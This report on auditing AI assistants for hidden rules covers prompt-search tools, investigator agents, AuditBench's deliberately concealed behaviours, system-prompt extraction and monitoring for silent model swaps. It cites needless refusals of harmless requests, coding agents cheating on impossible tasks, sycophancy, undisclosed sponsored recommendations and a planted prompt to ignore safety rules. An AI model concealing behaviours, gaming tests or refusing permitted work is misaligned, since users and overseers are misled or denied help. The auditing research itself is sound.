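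Half of GPT-2's prompts drew offensive text from Llama 3 8B after about 10,000 queries, and more than 80 percent did after about 15,000. Two earlier methods did worse. An auditor could look for hidden rules by changing the score, for instance by giving a point whenever an assistant refuses a harmless request, but 15,000 queries is a lot to send to a commercial service.

A prompt can score highly without revealing a special case. One of CALM's successful prompts was a senator's name followed by a phrase about repeated accusations, which the target model completed with a mention of sexual harassment. Most names would probably have produced the same completion, so the auditor would need to try the phrase with other names before concluding that the model treats that senator as a special case.

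The training also rewards whatever the scoring rule counts, including what it counts by mistake. Zheng and colleagues chose a word list over a neural classifier partly because small changes in wording can fool a classifier. But a word list misses insults that use ordinary words, and can count harmless sentences that contain a listed word.

### Combining descriptions of prompts

CALM rewards particular tokens, so it is poorly suited to finding rules that respond to meaning. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents SURF, a program that instead searches through descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian" or "The query is about cars".

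The auditor starts by describing the behaviour to look for, such as refusing harmless requests. In each round SURF draws up to five descriptions at a time, and a model writes prompts that fit them, typically 360 in total. The target answers, and a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each description $a$ the weight

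$$w(a) = \sum_{j} s_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of kept prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of descriptions behind it. Descriptions with more weight are more likely to come up in the next round. If questions about invoices keep getting refusals, SURF will write more questions about invoices.

Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel because each one ended up concentrating on different kinds of prompts. Over the full 20 rounds, this takes 108,000 prompts per behaviour. In the search for needless refusals, all 75 final prompts triggered refusals in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, but only 1 percent did in Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet, for example, refused to write routine PHP code whose description contained the words "invoice" and "voucher".

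SURF also found an unplanned and previously unreported rule in Tülu 3, which refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13. The published training data contained several examples of refusing to give technical details of that phone, and the model had apparently learned to refuse questions that mentioned it by name.

The descriptions in these searches came from the prompts in Tülu 3's training data, so SURF is unlikely to find a rule about something those prompts never mention.

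### Investigator agents

An investigator agent is a language model that runs the audit. It writes a message, reads the reply and decides what to try next. Anthropic released Petri, a widely used tool of this kind, in October 2025, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Petri audit begins with a seed instruction that specifies what an auditor model should test. The auditor invents a situation, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools that the target model tries to use. A judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) gives the total as 181. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

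The results depend heavily on what the auditor model knows. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. When they gave the auditor a real codebase for inspiration, the average cheating score for one pair of models fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. When they gave it records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, the score for another pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of that rise. A low Petri score can therefore mean that the auditor model lacked useful information. In a separate set of audits, OpenAI's safeguards often stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as the auditor because they flagged its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk.

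### AuditBench

Nobody knows how many hidden rules a commercial assistant has, so auditing one can't show how often an investigator succeeds. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, solved this by planting the behaviours themselves. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising proposed AI regulation. They taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess.

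The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and set that model's system prompt, and in most versions of the test it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

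| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 35.5% |
| Plain chat and 50 Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Plain chat and one of three special ways of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |

The special prompting methods all make the model continue a text instead of answering a question. It might continue a plain document, a reply the investigator has begun, or the user's side of the conversation. Training not to confess mostly covers the model's own answers, so these other texts can reveal more. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues also got their best results from such methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), using models they had trained to hide a secret word, an instruction or the user's gender.

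These techniques did not help Haiku on their own. It did better when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and Haiku received all the replies together.

In one planted behaviour, which closely resembles a hidden rule about users, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Haiku rarely discovered this through plain chat because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the helper had the model write the user's side of many conversations, some of the invented users said they worked there. Haiku then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies and identified the rule in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

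Petri's average was lower, but its results varied widely by behaviour. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, Haiku recognised models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with plain chat. For models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri's transcripts and 60 with plain chat. Petri could have come out ahead on a benchmark with a different mix of behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used an older set of 106 seeds, which were mostly about high-stakes sabotage.

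An outsider should expect results closer to 35.5 percent than to 58 percent, and lower still for well-hidden behaviour. Few chat products let users start the assistant's reply or make it write the user's messages, and most don't let them set the system prompt. Outsiders can still have a helper model write a hundred varied questions to ask in ordinary chat, but AuditBench did not test that combination, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain.

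Some of the failures may also be due to the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, a smaller model that Sheshadri and colleagues also used as a base. Only seven showed the planted behaviour in more than half of their replies to suitable prompts and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. But the success rates in the table come from the Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than ordinary Llama.

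### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator by checking whether their output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools that did well on this check did not help Haiku find the behaviour. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

Haiku often left good tools unused or used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue plain text, it never did. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

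Some tools distracted Haiku. After reading Petri's summaries, it sent the model about a third as many messages of its own as it did with plain chat. In half of these runs, it used those messages to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise. As a result, it missed behaviours that a few ordinary conversations would have shown.

Haiku also misidentified a planted behaviour that makes the model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this behaviour, but Haiku classified it as flattery. Checking whether a transcript fits a known behaviour is much easier than identifying the right behaviour among thousands of possible ones.

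The gap depends on how well a tool is built. One of AuditBench's tools alters a model's internal computations to make it more honest, and it cut Haiku's overall success rate to 22.3 percent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version that raised success from 35–39 percent to 83–91 percent on the models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Outsiders can't use this tool, but they can improve their own. An auditor with a thousand strange replies could have several people or models read them separately and write down possible rules before anyone tests one.

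### Retesting every find

A search over thousands of prompts will turn up flukes. Suppose an assistant has no special rules but randomly refuses 20 percent of mildly delicate requests. Under the crawler's test of six requests, a term has about a 10 percent chance of getting three or more refusals, so a crawl through 1,000 such terms would falsely report about 99 forbidden topics.

The auditor can remove nearly all of the flukes by sending 20 new requests about each reported term and keeping only terms that get at least 10 refusals. A fluke passes this test about once in 400 tries, so on average one would survive every four crawls. A topic the assistant really refuses 70 percent of the time would pass 98 percent of the time.

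The retest must use new replies. A real effect usually looks weaker then, because the search favours prompts that happened to get extreme replies, so the auditor should report the rate from the retest.

Flukes can do more damage when a search uses its results to choose later prompts. SURF keeps its highest-scoring prompts without sending them again, so a lucky score can influence many later rounds. The crawler can use part of its budget exploring topics related to one that the model doesn't really refuse. Sending a prompt again before using it to guide the search would take more messages but reduce this waste.

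Murray and colleagues retested the top 45 prompts from each search by rewording each one 20 times and collecting 100 replies to every rewording, or 90,000 replies per search. In most searches the unwanted behaviour appeared in tens of percent of the replies, only slightly less often than with the original wording, so these finds were not flukes.

Rewording a prompt can also hide a real special case. SURF reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 rejects some correct sums. It answered no to "Is 2+5=7?" in all 20 tries, but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Would 2+5=7?" An auditor who retested with only those two rewordings would have dismissed the problem. Auditors should therefore resend the exact prompt several times before trying new wordings.

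An auditor also needs to test each of an investigator's guesses separately, with new prompts and matched placebos, before trying to isolate the trigger. A successful run in AuditBench could contain nine wrong guesses and one right one, and an auditor of a real assistant has no answer key to tell them apart.

The retest should also be run in the product people use, because a special case that an auditor finds through the API may hardly ever appear in the app. Murray and colleagues ran most of their searches through APIs without a system prompt. When they added the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude, the unwanted behaviours became much rarer but did not vanish.

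## Working out which layer applies a rule, and why it exists

A retest can confirm that an assistant treats an input specially, but it does not show whether a filter, the system prompt or the weights are responsible. To find out, the auditor sends the same input through different routes. Most big assistants have at least a consumer app and an API. Some developers also publish a model's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's servers.

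### The same input by different routes

Each route skips some layers. If the special treatment disappears on one route, the rule probably sits in a layer that the route skips.

| Where the special treatment appears | Where the rule probably sits |
|---|---|
| In the app but not through the API | The app's system prompt, filters or router |
| In the app and through the API, but not in the downloaded weights | A filter or hidden instruction on the company's servers, or a different version of the model |
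| On every route, including the downloaded weights | The weights |
| In the app with one model but not with another | The first model's weights, or a filter that covers only that model |

An auditor can't tell whether a rule comes from a model's weights by switching models inside the app, because a company can attach a filter to a single model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

ChatGPT's block on writing certain names is a clear case of a rule in the app, because it did not affect OpenAI's API (Willison, 2024). The models could therefore write the names, which rules out the weights as the source unless the app was running a different version of the model. An instruction in the app's system prompt was still possible, but a model following an instruction declines in words rather than ending the chat with an error halfway through a name. The remaining explanation is a filter on the app's output.

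Most cases are less clear, because apps and APIs also differ on ordinary questions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent each prompt to both the app and the API of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds, so that an update could not affect only one side. They turned off memory and opened a new chat for every question. The API's answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. One test presented the same quarrel from each party's point of view. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both parties in 27 percent of quarrels through the API and 56 percent in the app.

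*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports a similar test of four assistants with 1,000 quarrels. The apps generally flattered users more than the APIs did, but DeepSeek was more flattering through its API, where it sided with both parties in 82.3 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent in its app.

An auditor can allow for such general differences by sending placebos by both routes. If $r$ is the refusal rate, $s$ the suspect input and $p$ the average placebo, the special treatment that belongs to the app alone is

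$$D = (r_{\text{app},s} - r_{\text{app},p}) - (r_{\text{API},s} - r_{\text{API},p})$$

Suppose an assistant refuses 40 percent of requests about Ingrid Solvang, the town councillor, in the app and 12 percent through the API. For the placebo councillors, the rates are 14 and 10 percent. The gap between Solvang and the placebos is 26 points in the app and 2 points through the API, so $D$ is 24 points, and nearly all the special treatment comes from something only the app has. If the API had refused 36 percent of requests about Solvang, $D$ would be zero, and the rule would be in something both routes share.

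The app side of such a test is slow. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent at most 150 messages every three hours, and at that pace 2,000 messages take 40 hours. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated use of its app.

Testing through the API doesn't isolate the model either. In August 2025, Willison described an undocumented system prompt that OpenAI's API added to GPT-5, and he presumed that it outranked the instructions developers wrote. A model with the same name can also behave differently through the API and on the website. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a 2026 study of how models judge pseudo-science, found that Grok 4.1 Fast gave one claim similar scores through the API and on the website in November 2025 (74.8 and 71.7). In another round, the API still consistently gave 75, while the website often gave zero.

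An auditor can test a model without any of the company's other layers only by running downloaded weights. The auditor should run them in the format that the company uses, since a compressed copy of R1-1776 refused questions that the full version answered.

### Clues in the output

A model only writes text, so if the app shows an error, closes the chat or charges a different account, the software around the model is responsible. When the string "HERMES.md" in a commit message made Claude Code draw on paid credit, the rule must have been in Anthropic's request handling or billing, because the model does not choose which account is charged. A tester could narrow this down by typing the string into the user's own message. If that had the same effect, the check would cover the whole request and not just the commit messages.

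A reply that breaks off midway suggests an output filter, because an input filter would have stopped the reply from starting. Lost connections and length limits also cut replies short, but a lost connection does so at unpredictable points and a length limit at about the same length each time, whereas a filter stops the reply at the same word, wherever it appears.

Response time can show whether a message reached the model. Suppose an assistant's replies, including refusals, normally begin after about two seconds, but refusals on one topic begin after 0.3 seconds. An input filter probably sent those refusals. The auditor should measure the time to the first word, not to the end of the reply, because refusals are short and finish early whatever wrote them. An unusually slow reply may mean that a router chose a slower model or that an output filter triggered a rewrite. Server load also affects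 response time, so the auditor should alternate suspect messages with placebos.

If an assistant's visible reasoning plans a full answer and the reply then refuses, the refusal may come from an output filter or from the model's weights. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for the Falun Gong, the reasoning sometimes included a concern that helping might be against policies, a decision to focus on the technical side and a detailed plan. The reply was then "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." CrowdStrike was running the raw model, so the refusal had to come from the weights. In DeepSeek's app, the same refusal would have looked like the work of a filter.

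Training may have taught R1 to refuse requests connected with certain groups but done less to change its reasoning. This is a simpler explanation than the built-in device suggested by CrowdStrike's name for the behaviour, "intrinsic kill switch". It would also explain why R1 refused only 45 percent of these requests, since a switch that reacted to the name would have stopped nearly all of them.

### What extracted system prompts show

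Outsiders can sometimes read the system prompt, either because the company publishes it or because someone gets the model to print it. Kevin Schaul's May 2026 Washington Post article, "See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this ...", covered Ásgeir Thor Johnson's collection of such prompts, according to RC Trust. Most of the instructions concern the assistant's personality or company policy, in.gr reports. One forbids Claude to reproduce even a single verse of song lyrics.

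An auditor can test such a line by asking for a verse of a song whose copyright expired a century ago. If Claude also refuses this request, the instruction explains the refusal better than general caution about copyright does.

These texts may not be fully reliable. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 prompts from 62 companies, including Johnson's collection. For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked prompt with the one Anthropic published. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. In four of the five pairs, the leaked text contained between 76 and 94 percent of the published text's five-word sequences, so those leaks were largely genuine. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 38 percent.

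The match does not show that the other 17,000 or so words are authentic, because there is no official version to compare them with. The researchers roughly classified the text and found that these words are mostly instructions for using tools, and that safety rules make up a smaller share of the leaked prompts than of the published ones. A hidden rule could be anywhere in that extra text.

Leaks are also a poor guide to when a rule began. Anthropic added or removed about 1,300 to 1,400 words on average between one published Claude prompt and the next, while the average change in a series of leaked Claude prompts was about 15,000 words. Patsakis and colleagues attribute the difference to how people captured the leaks. A line that appears in one leak but not the next may have been missed in the second copy.

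xAI publishes the system prompt for its chatbot Grok, which allows another check on extraction. *Just Ask* (2026) compared the published prompt with one extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast and got a semantic similarity of 0.89. This shows that the extraction captured the general content, but it is weak evidence that any single sentence is accurate, since dropping a "not" from a long prompt would hardly change the score.

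### Testing whether a prompt is in use

An extracted prompt may be out of date, so the auditor needs to check whether the assistant still follows it. One way is to build a copy of the assistant by giving the extracted prompt to the same model through the API. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) suggests this for Khanmigo, a tutoring assistant whose underlying model was publicly known, and warns that a copy may not match the real assistant.

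Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested such copies. Adding circulated system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average accuracy gap between the two (counting gaps in either direction) only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature did not close the gap either. A copy can therefore mislead an auditor about the assistant as a whole.

A copy is more useful for testing one sentence. An auditor could make two copies of Codex, one with the whole extracted prompt and one without the sentence about goblins and gremlins, and ask each for informal explanations of why a program is slow. Suppose gremlins come up in 1 percent of replies from the copy with the sentence and 10 percent from the copy without it. The probability that Codex itself never mentions them in 50 replies would be $0.99^{50}$, or 61 percent, with the sentence and $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5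 percent, without it. That result is about 120 times as likely if the sentence is in use. The comparison assumes that one of the copies behaves like the real Codex, and it would mislead if OpenAI had since trained the habit out of the model.

Sentences that supply facts are easier to test. Willison quotes a notice in Claude's system prompt that gives the dates on which Anthropic suspended and restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and July 2026. According to the notice, these events came after the end of Claude's training data. If a model with web search off gives the dates in the app but not through the API, it is almost certainly getting them from that notice.

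General statistical tests can detect that a prompt has changed without identifying the new text. *You've Changed* (2025) measures linguistic features in two large samples of a model's writing and compares them with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method can detect subtle instructions slipped into the input, but it would also flag a change of model.

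Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *AgentProv* while trying to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly serve another. When they added a system prompt to an unchanged model, two earlier tests based on wording reported a different model 67 and 53 percent of the time.

Their own test looks at which tool the model picks when several would do equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo for sending an email. It presents 20 such choices 50 times each and compares the results with a permutation test. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised a false alarm in only 7 percent of cases where a system prompt had been added. An auditor can run both kinds of test. If the wording has changed but the tool choices have not, the most likely explanation is the same model with new instructions.

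The number of input tokens, which many APIs report, is an even easier clue to check. If a 10-token message counts as 400 tokens, the service has probably added text of its own. A few extra tokens mean little, because every service adds some to mark where a message begins and ends.

### The Grok instructions

How a company fixes a behaviour can also point to its source. After Grok went on an antisemitic rant in July 2025, xAI removed an instruction for Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, according to in.gr. xAI may have removed the instruction because it thought the instruction had contributed to the rant.

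Critics also accused Grok of often basing its answers on Musk's posts. In that case, the fix was an extra instruction. If someone asks for Grok's personal opinion on a politically contested subject that needs no search, Grok must not search, and it must not rely on its own earlier answers or the views of Musk or xAI.

If a line in the prompt had told Grok to follow Musk, xAI could have deleted that line. xAI added a prohibition instead, which suggests that the habit came from the weights or from the way Grok searched for information. OpenAI's goblin rule similarly suppresses a habit that ChatGPT had already developed. This evidence is indirect, and it doesn't show whether anyone at xAI had wanted Grok to echo Musk, only that xAI later wanted it to stop.

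### Asking the assistant about its rules

Asking the assistant whether it has a rule helps little when the rule is in a filter, as ChatGPT's guesses about the "David Mayer" error showed. A model can read its system prompt, but companies often tell it not to reveal the contents. Patsakis and colleagues found defences against manipulation in prompts from 35 of 62 companies, and most of those companies relied only on an instruction not to disclose the prompt.

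Models also follow instructions without mentioning them. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, which SoylentNews summarises, Wu, Liu and colleagues told 23 models to prefer a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Eighteen recommended it more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in only 28 percent of cases, but never mentioned the sponsorship when it did. The users had not asked about sponsorship, so the result shows that a model may stay silent about an instruction, but doesn't show that it would lie if asked.

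A rule in the weights is even harder to learn about by asking the model, because the model may have no description of it. A model can also act on something it won't state. For example, Cywiński and colleagues' model gave hints about a secret word that it wouldn't reveal.

An assistant's admission that it has a rule is not much better evidence than a denial, because an assistant that tends to agree with its users may admit to a rule when the question assumes one. The auditor can check for this by also asking about an invented rule. If the assistant admits to special treatment of Portugal, the invented case, as readily as of Tibet, its admission about Tibet is worthless as evidence. A consistent and specific answer is still a useful lead to test against the assistant's behaviour.

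### Deliberate rules, misfires and side effects

Knowing which layer applies a rule helps explain why the rule exists. Someone has to write an instruction or set up a filter, so a rule in either place is deliberate or a misfire of a deliberate rule. A rule in the weights could also be an unintended side effect of training.

The most direct evidence of a deliberate rule is the written rule itself. Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), which draws on a report in Wired, describes about 100 blocks of hidden text that the privacy firm Redact found in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. The blocks were instructions for the support chatbot, and one section was titled "What not to say". The chatbot was not to recommend contacting any data protection authority, and it was not to mention privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR even if the user brought them up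 first.

A WhatsApp spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wanted its support chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. This reason fits another instruction, which told the chatbot not to interpret the terms of service. It fits the instruction about regulators less well, since telling someone where to complain is not legal advice. The wording of the instructions shows that the rule was deliberate, but the motive is still debatable. Black-box tests would have left more doubt, because a chatbot that never names a regulator could be following an order or could simply have learned to stick to questions about the app.

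When a rule misfires, it often catches something harmless that resembles a plausible target. "HERMES.md" is a good example, if Arthur is right that the real target was outside tools. The refunds are also consistent with a mistake, although a company might refund customers to end bad publicity.

Test inputs seldom reveal why a rule exists, as ChatGPT's blocked names show. "Brian Hood" and "David Mayer" produced the same error in the same app. OpenAI had blocked Hood's name after he complained, but said a tool had flagged Mayer's by mistake. Sending more messages could not have revealed this difference. The evidence for it came from OpenAI's statements, Hood's public dispute and the fix, which unblocked only Mayer's name.

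In terms of probability, a test result changes the odds between two origins only if one origin makes that result more likely:

$$\frac{P(\text{deliberate} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{mistake} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{deliberate})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{mistake})} \times \frac{P(\text{deliberate})}{P(\text{mistake})}$$

If the same name would produce the same error under either origin, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds don't change no matter how many messages the auditor sends.

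Training data is the best evidence for side effects of training. Tülu 3's refusals about the iPhone 13 were traceable because its developers had published the examples it learned from. DeepSeek has not offered a comparable explanation for R1's less secure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the problem, but it suggests that Chinese rules requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" led DeepSeek to add political training. R1 may then have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and so written less secure code when they appeared. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose.

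Testing R1 on other tasks could make this explanation more or less likely. If R1 had learned a general negative association, its translations and arithmetic for Uyghur customers should also get worse. If only its code got worse, the association would be less likely and training aimed at code more plausible. But an engineer could also have deliberately trained R1 to do worse at everything for those customers, so even a clear result would not show what DeepSeek intended. To find that out, outsiders would need DeepSeek's training data, its internal instructions or an account from someone who worked on the model.

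## Detecting rules that change over time or differ between users

ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer" on the last weekend of November 2024, but by the following Tuesday it would. Auditors testing at those two times would have reported opposite results, both correctly. An audit describes a system on one date and through one account, so an auditor has to repeat the test to learn whether an input gets the same treatment later, in another country or for another customer.

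### Monitoring with a fixed set of prompts

Auditors usually detect change by sending the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing each round of answers with the first. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes AI Watchman, which does this every two weeks. It asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat texts about social issues and tracks the results by category. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more Israel-related content, without any announcement. The researchers think the war in Gaza may have contributed, but refusal counts aren't enough to confirm that.

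An auditor who tests once a day at a threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 false alarms a year. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) address this with e-values in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. An e-value is a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. If that holds in every round regardless of earlier results, the running product of the e-values has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. An unlucky first round can still distort the results, because every later round is compared with it.

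The program Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers' embeddings by energy distance, with a permutation test for the p-value. In trials on its developers' own server, it detected a switch to a new model, a compressed copy of the original model or different serving software in the next round, but it took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

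Leshin and colleagues also monitored one open model, Kimi K2, at several hosting companies. In November 2025 nearly every round at DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the service run by Kimi's developer, Moonshot, set off none. In December an alarm correctly flagged a change at another host, Parasail, but the change was not to a rule. Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

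### The rank-based uniformity test

Monitoring can't reveal a change that happened before the first round. If a model's weights are public, the auditor can run a trusted copy and compare its responses with the service's. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test, where the null hypothesis is that the two response distributions are the same.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a version that needs only one answer per prompt from the service:

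1. Choose 100 prompts from real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. Send each prompt once to the service and 100 times to the local copy, with the same settings.
3. Score every reply with the local copy. For each token, the copy lists all possible next tokens from likeliest to least likely, and the auditor notes the token's position in that list. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a reply made only of first choices scores 0.
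4. For each prompt $i$, find the share of the 100 local replies that score lower than the service's reply, and break ties at random:

$$r_i = \frac{L_i + U_i T_i}{100}$$

Here, $L_i$ is the number of local replies that score lower than the service's reply, $T_i$ is the number that score the same, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

5. Test whether the 100 values of $r_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the service runs the same model. The Cramér–von Mises test sorts them and measures how far they are from perfectly even spacing:

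$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{1200} + \sum_{k=1}^{100}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{100}\right)^2$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest of the 100 values.

If the service runs an altered model that more often picks tokens the local copy considers unlikely, the values cluster near 1. If values become steadily more common towards 1 and average 0.6 instead of 0.5, the test will detect the difference with 100 prompts about nine times in ten. If they average 0.55, it will succeed only about four times in ten.

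The test sends the service 100 different messages that real people might have sent, once each. Earlier tests used special prompts or repeated the same prompt many times, which a dishonest company could recognise.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a swap as the share of swapped replies rose from 0 to 100 percent, then averaged the detection rates over all shares. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a test that flagged swaps only as often as its permitted 5 percent false-alarm rate would score 0.05.

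| What the service secretly ran | Score |
|---|---|
| The model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 0.39–0.64 |
| The model compressed to 8 bits per weight | 0.05–0.13 |
| The model with a hidden prompt telling it to ignore its safety rules | 0.86–0.90 |

The test also detected extra training on 500 examples within the first pass through them, and it beat two rival tests when the service ran a different model altogether. It could barely detect 8-bit compression. The hidden-prompt result is the most relevant for an auditor looking for rules, since it shows that the test can detect an undisclosed instruction if it affects most replies.

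On live services, the test by Zhu and colleagues flagged Llama 3.2 3B in 96 percent of trials at one hosting company and 99 percent at another. A rival test that compares replies letter by letter flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face in every trial, but only because that service dropped the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent. Their own test had flagged that model in 19 percent of trials even before the space was restored.

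### Comparing features of the text

An auditor can't use the rank-based test on ChatGPT or Claude because their weights are secret, but can compare simple features of old and new replies. *You've Changed* takes this approach with fictional reviews, news stories and tweets written by two old OpenAI models and mixed in different proportions.

Word count was the most sensitive feature. With 11,000 texts per sample, it detected 97 percent of 3-percentage-point shifts in the mixture but no 2-point shifts. With 22,000 texts, it detected 84 percent of 2-point shifts but no 1-point shifts.

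In another experiment, Llama 3 70B wrote 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts. One was plain, one added that the model was the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and one added that it was the brightest and happiest. Both additions came with an instruction to ignore them. The test easily detected both additions, but both lowered the average sentiment score, from 0.584 to 0.420 with the sad one and to 0.480 with the happy one. Someone who saw only the drop with the happy addition would probably have guessed that the model had been told to be gloomier.

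### Cheap alarms

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to monitor models with far fewer tokens by using border inputs, which are prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the model stops returning one of the two tokens.

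The method finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and later checks need only three new answers to each. On altered copies of nine open models, it gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90 percent of the time. Checking hourly for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices, while the next best method that sees only the output needed $67 to do nearly as well.

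Monitoring 53 commercial services for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The method needs a temperature at or near 0, so it doesn't work on models such as Claude Sonnet 5 that don't accept the setting.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers reads the probabilities that some APIs report with each token. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used it to monitor 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The method can't tell a hardware change from a new model, so the researchers recommend using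 it to prompt closer investigation.

### Why an average misses a narrow rule

A rule that affects few inputs hardly changes the results of these general tests. A set of 100 ordinary prompts would have had only about a 3 percent chance of including at least one that triggered Fable 5's research safeguard, and a single odd reply among 100 would not have changed the result.

To catch new rules, an auditor therefore needs prompts on the topics where rules are likely, and a separate result for each topic. Suppose a panel covers 50 topics, and the assistant starts refusing 25 percent of requests about one of them instead of 5 percent. The average refusal rate rises only from 5 to 5.4 percent, and detecting that rise would take about 48,000 answers on each date. Testing each topic separately, with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, takes about 107 answers per topic, or 5,350 on each date.

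Using both approaches helps distinguish a new rule from a new model. If refusals rise on one topic while a general test finds no change, the company has probably added a narrow rule. If the general test also finds a change, the new refusals may be a side effect of a new model, and the auditor should repeat the placebo tests before attributing them to a rule.

### Silent routing between models

An assistant can also change during a working day. On 12 February 2026, a programmer using GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, noticed that it had suddenly become much slower and felt very different. The programmer turned on the software's logs and found a finished reply recorded under the model name "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", then posted the log in *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on Hacker News, and complained that the switch had been silent.

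According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI may send requests to GPT-5.2 when automated systems detect what looks like cybersecurity work, including harmless work that resembles it. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* said that users could verify themselves to regain access and that OpenAI planned to add notices to all its Codex products. This explanation fits the case, but the log doesn't record a reason for the switch, so it may have had another cause. By the end of April, Codex displayed a notice and the API's logs named the replacement model (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*).

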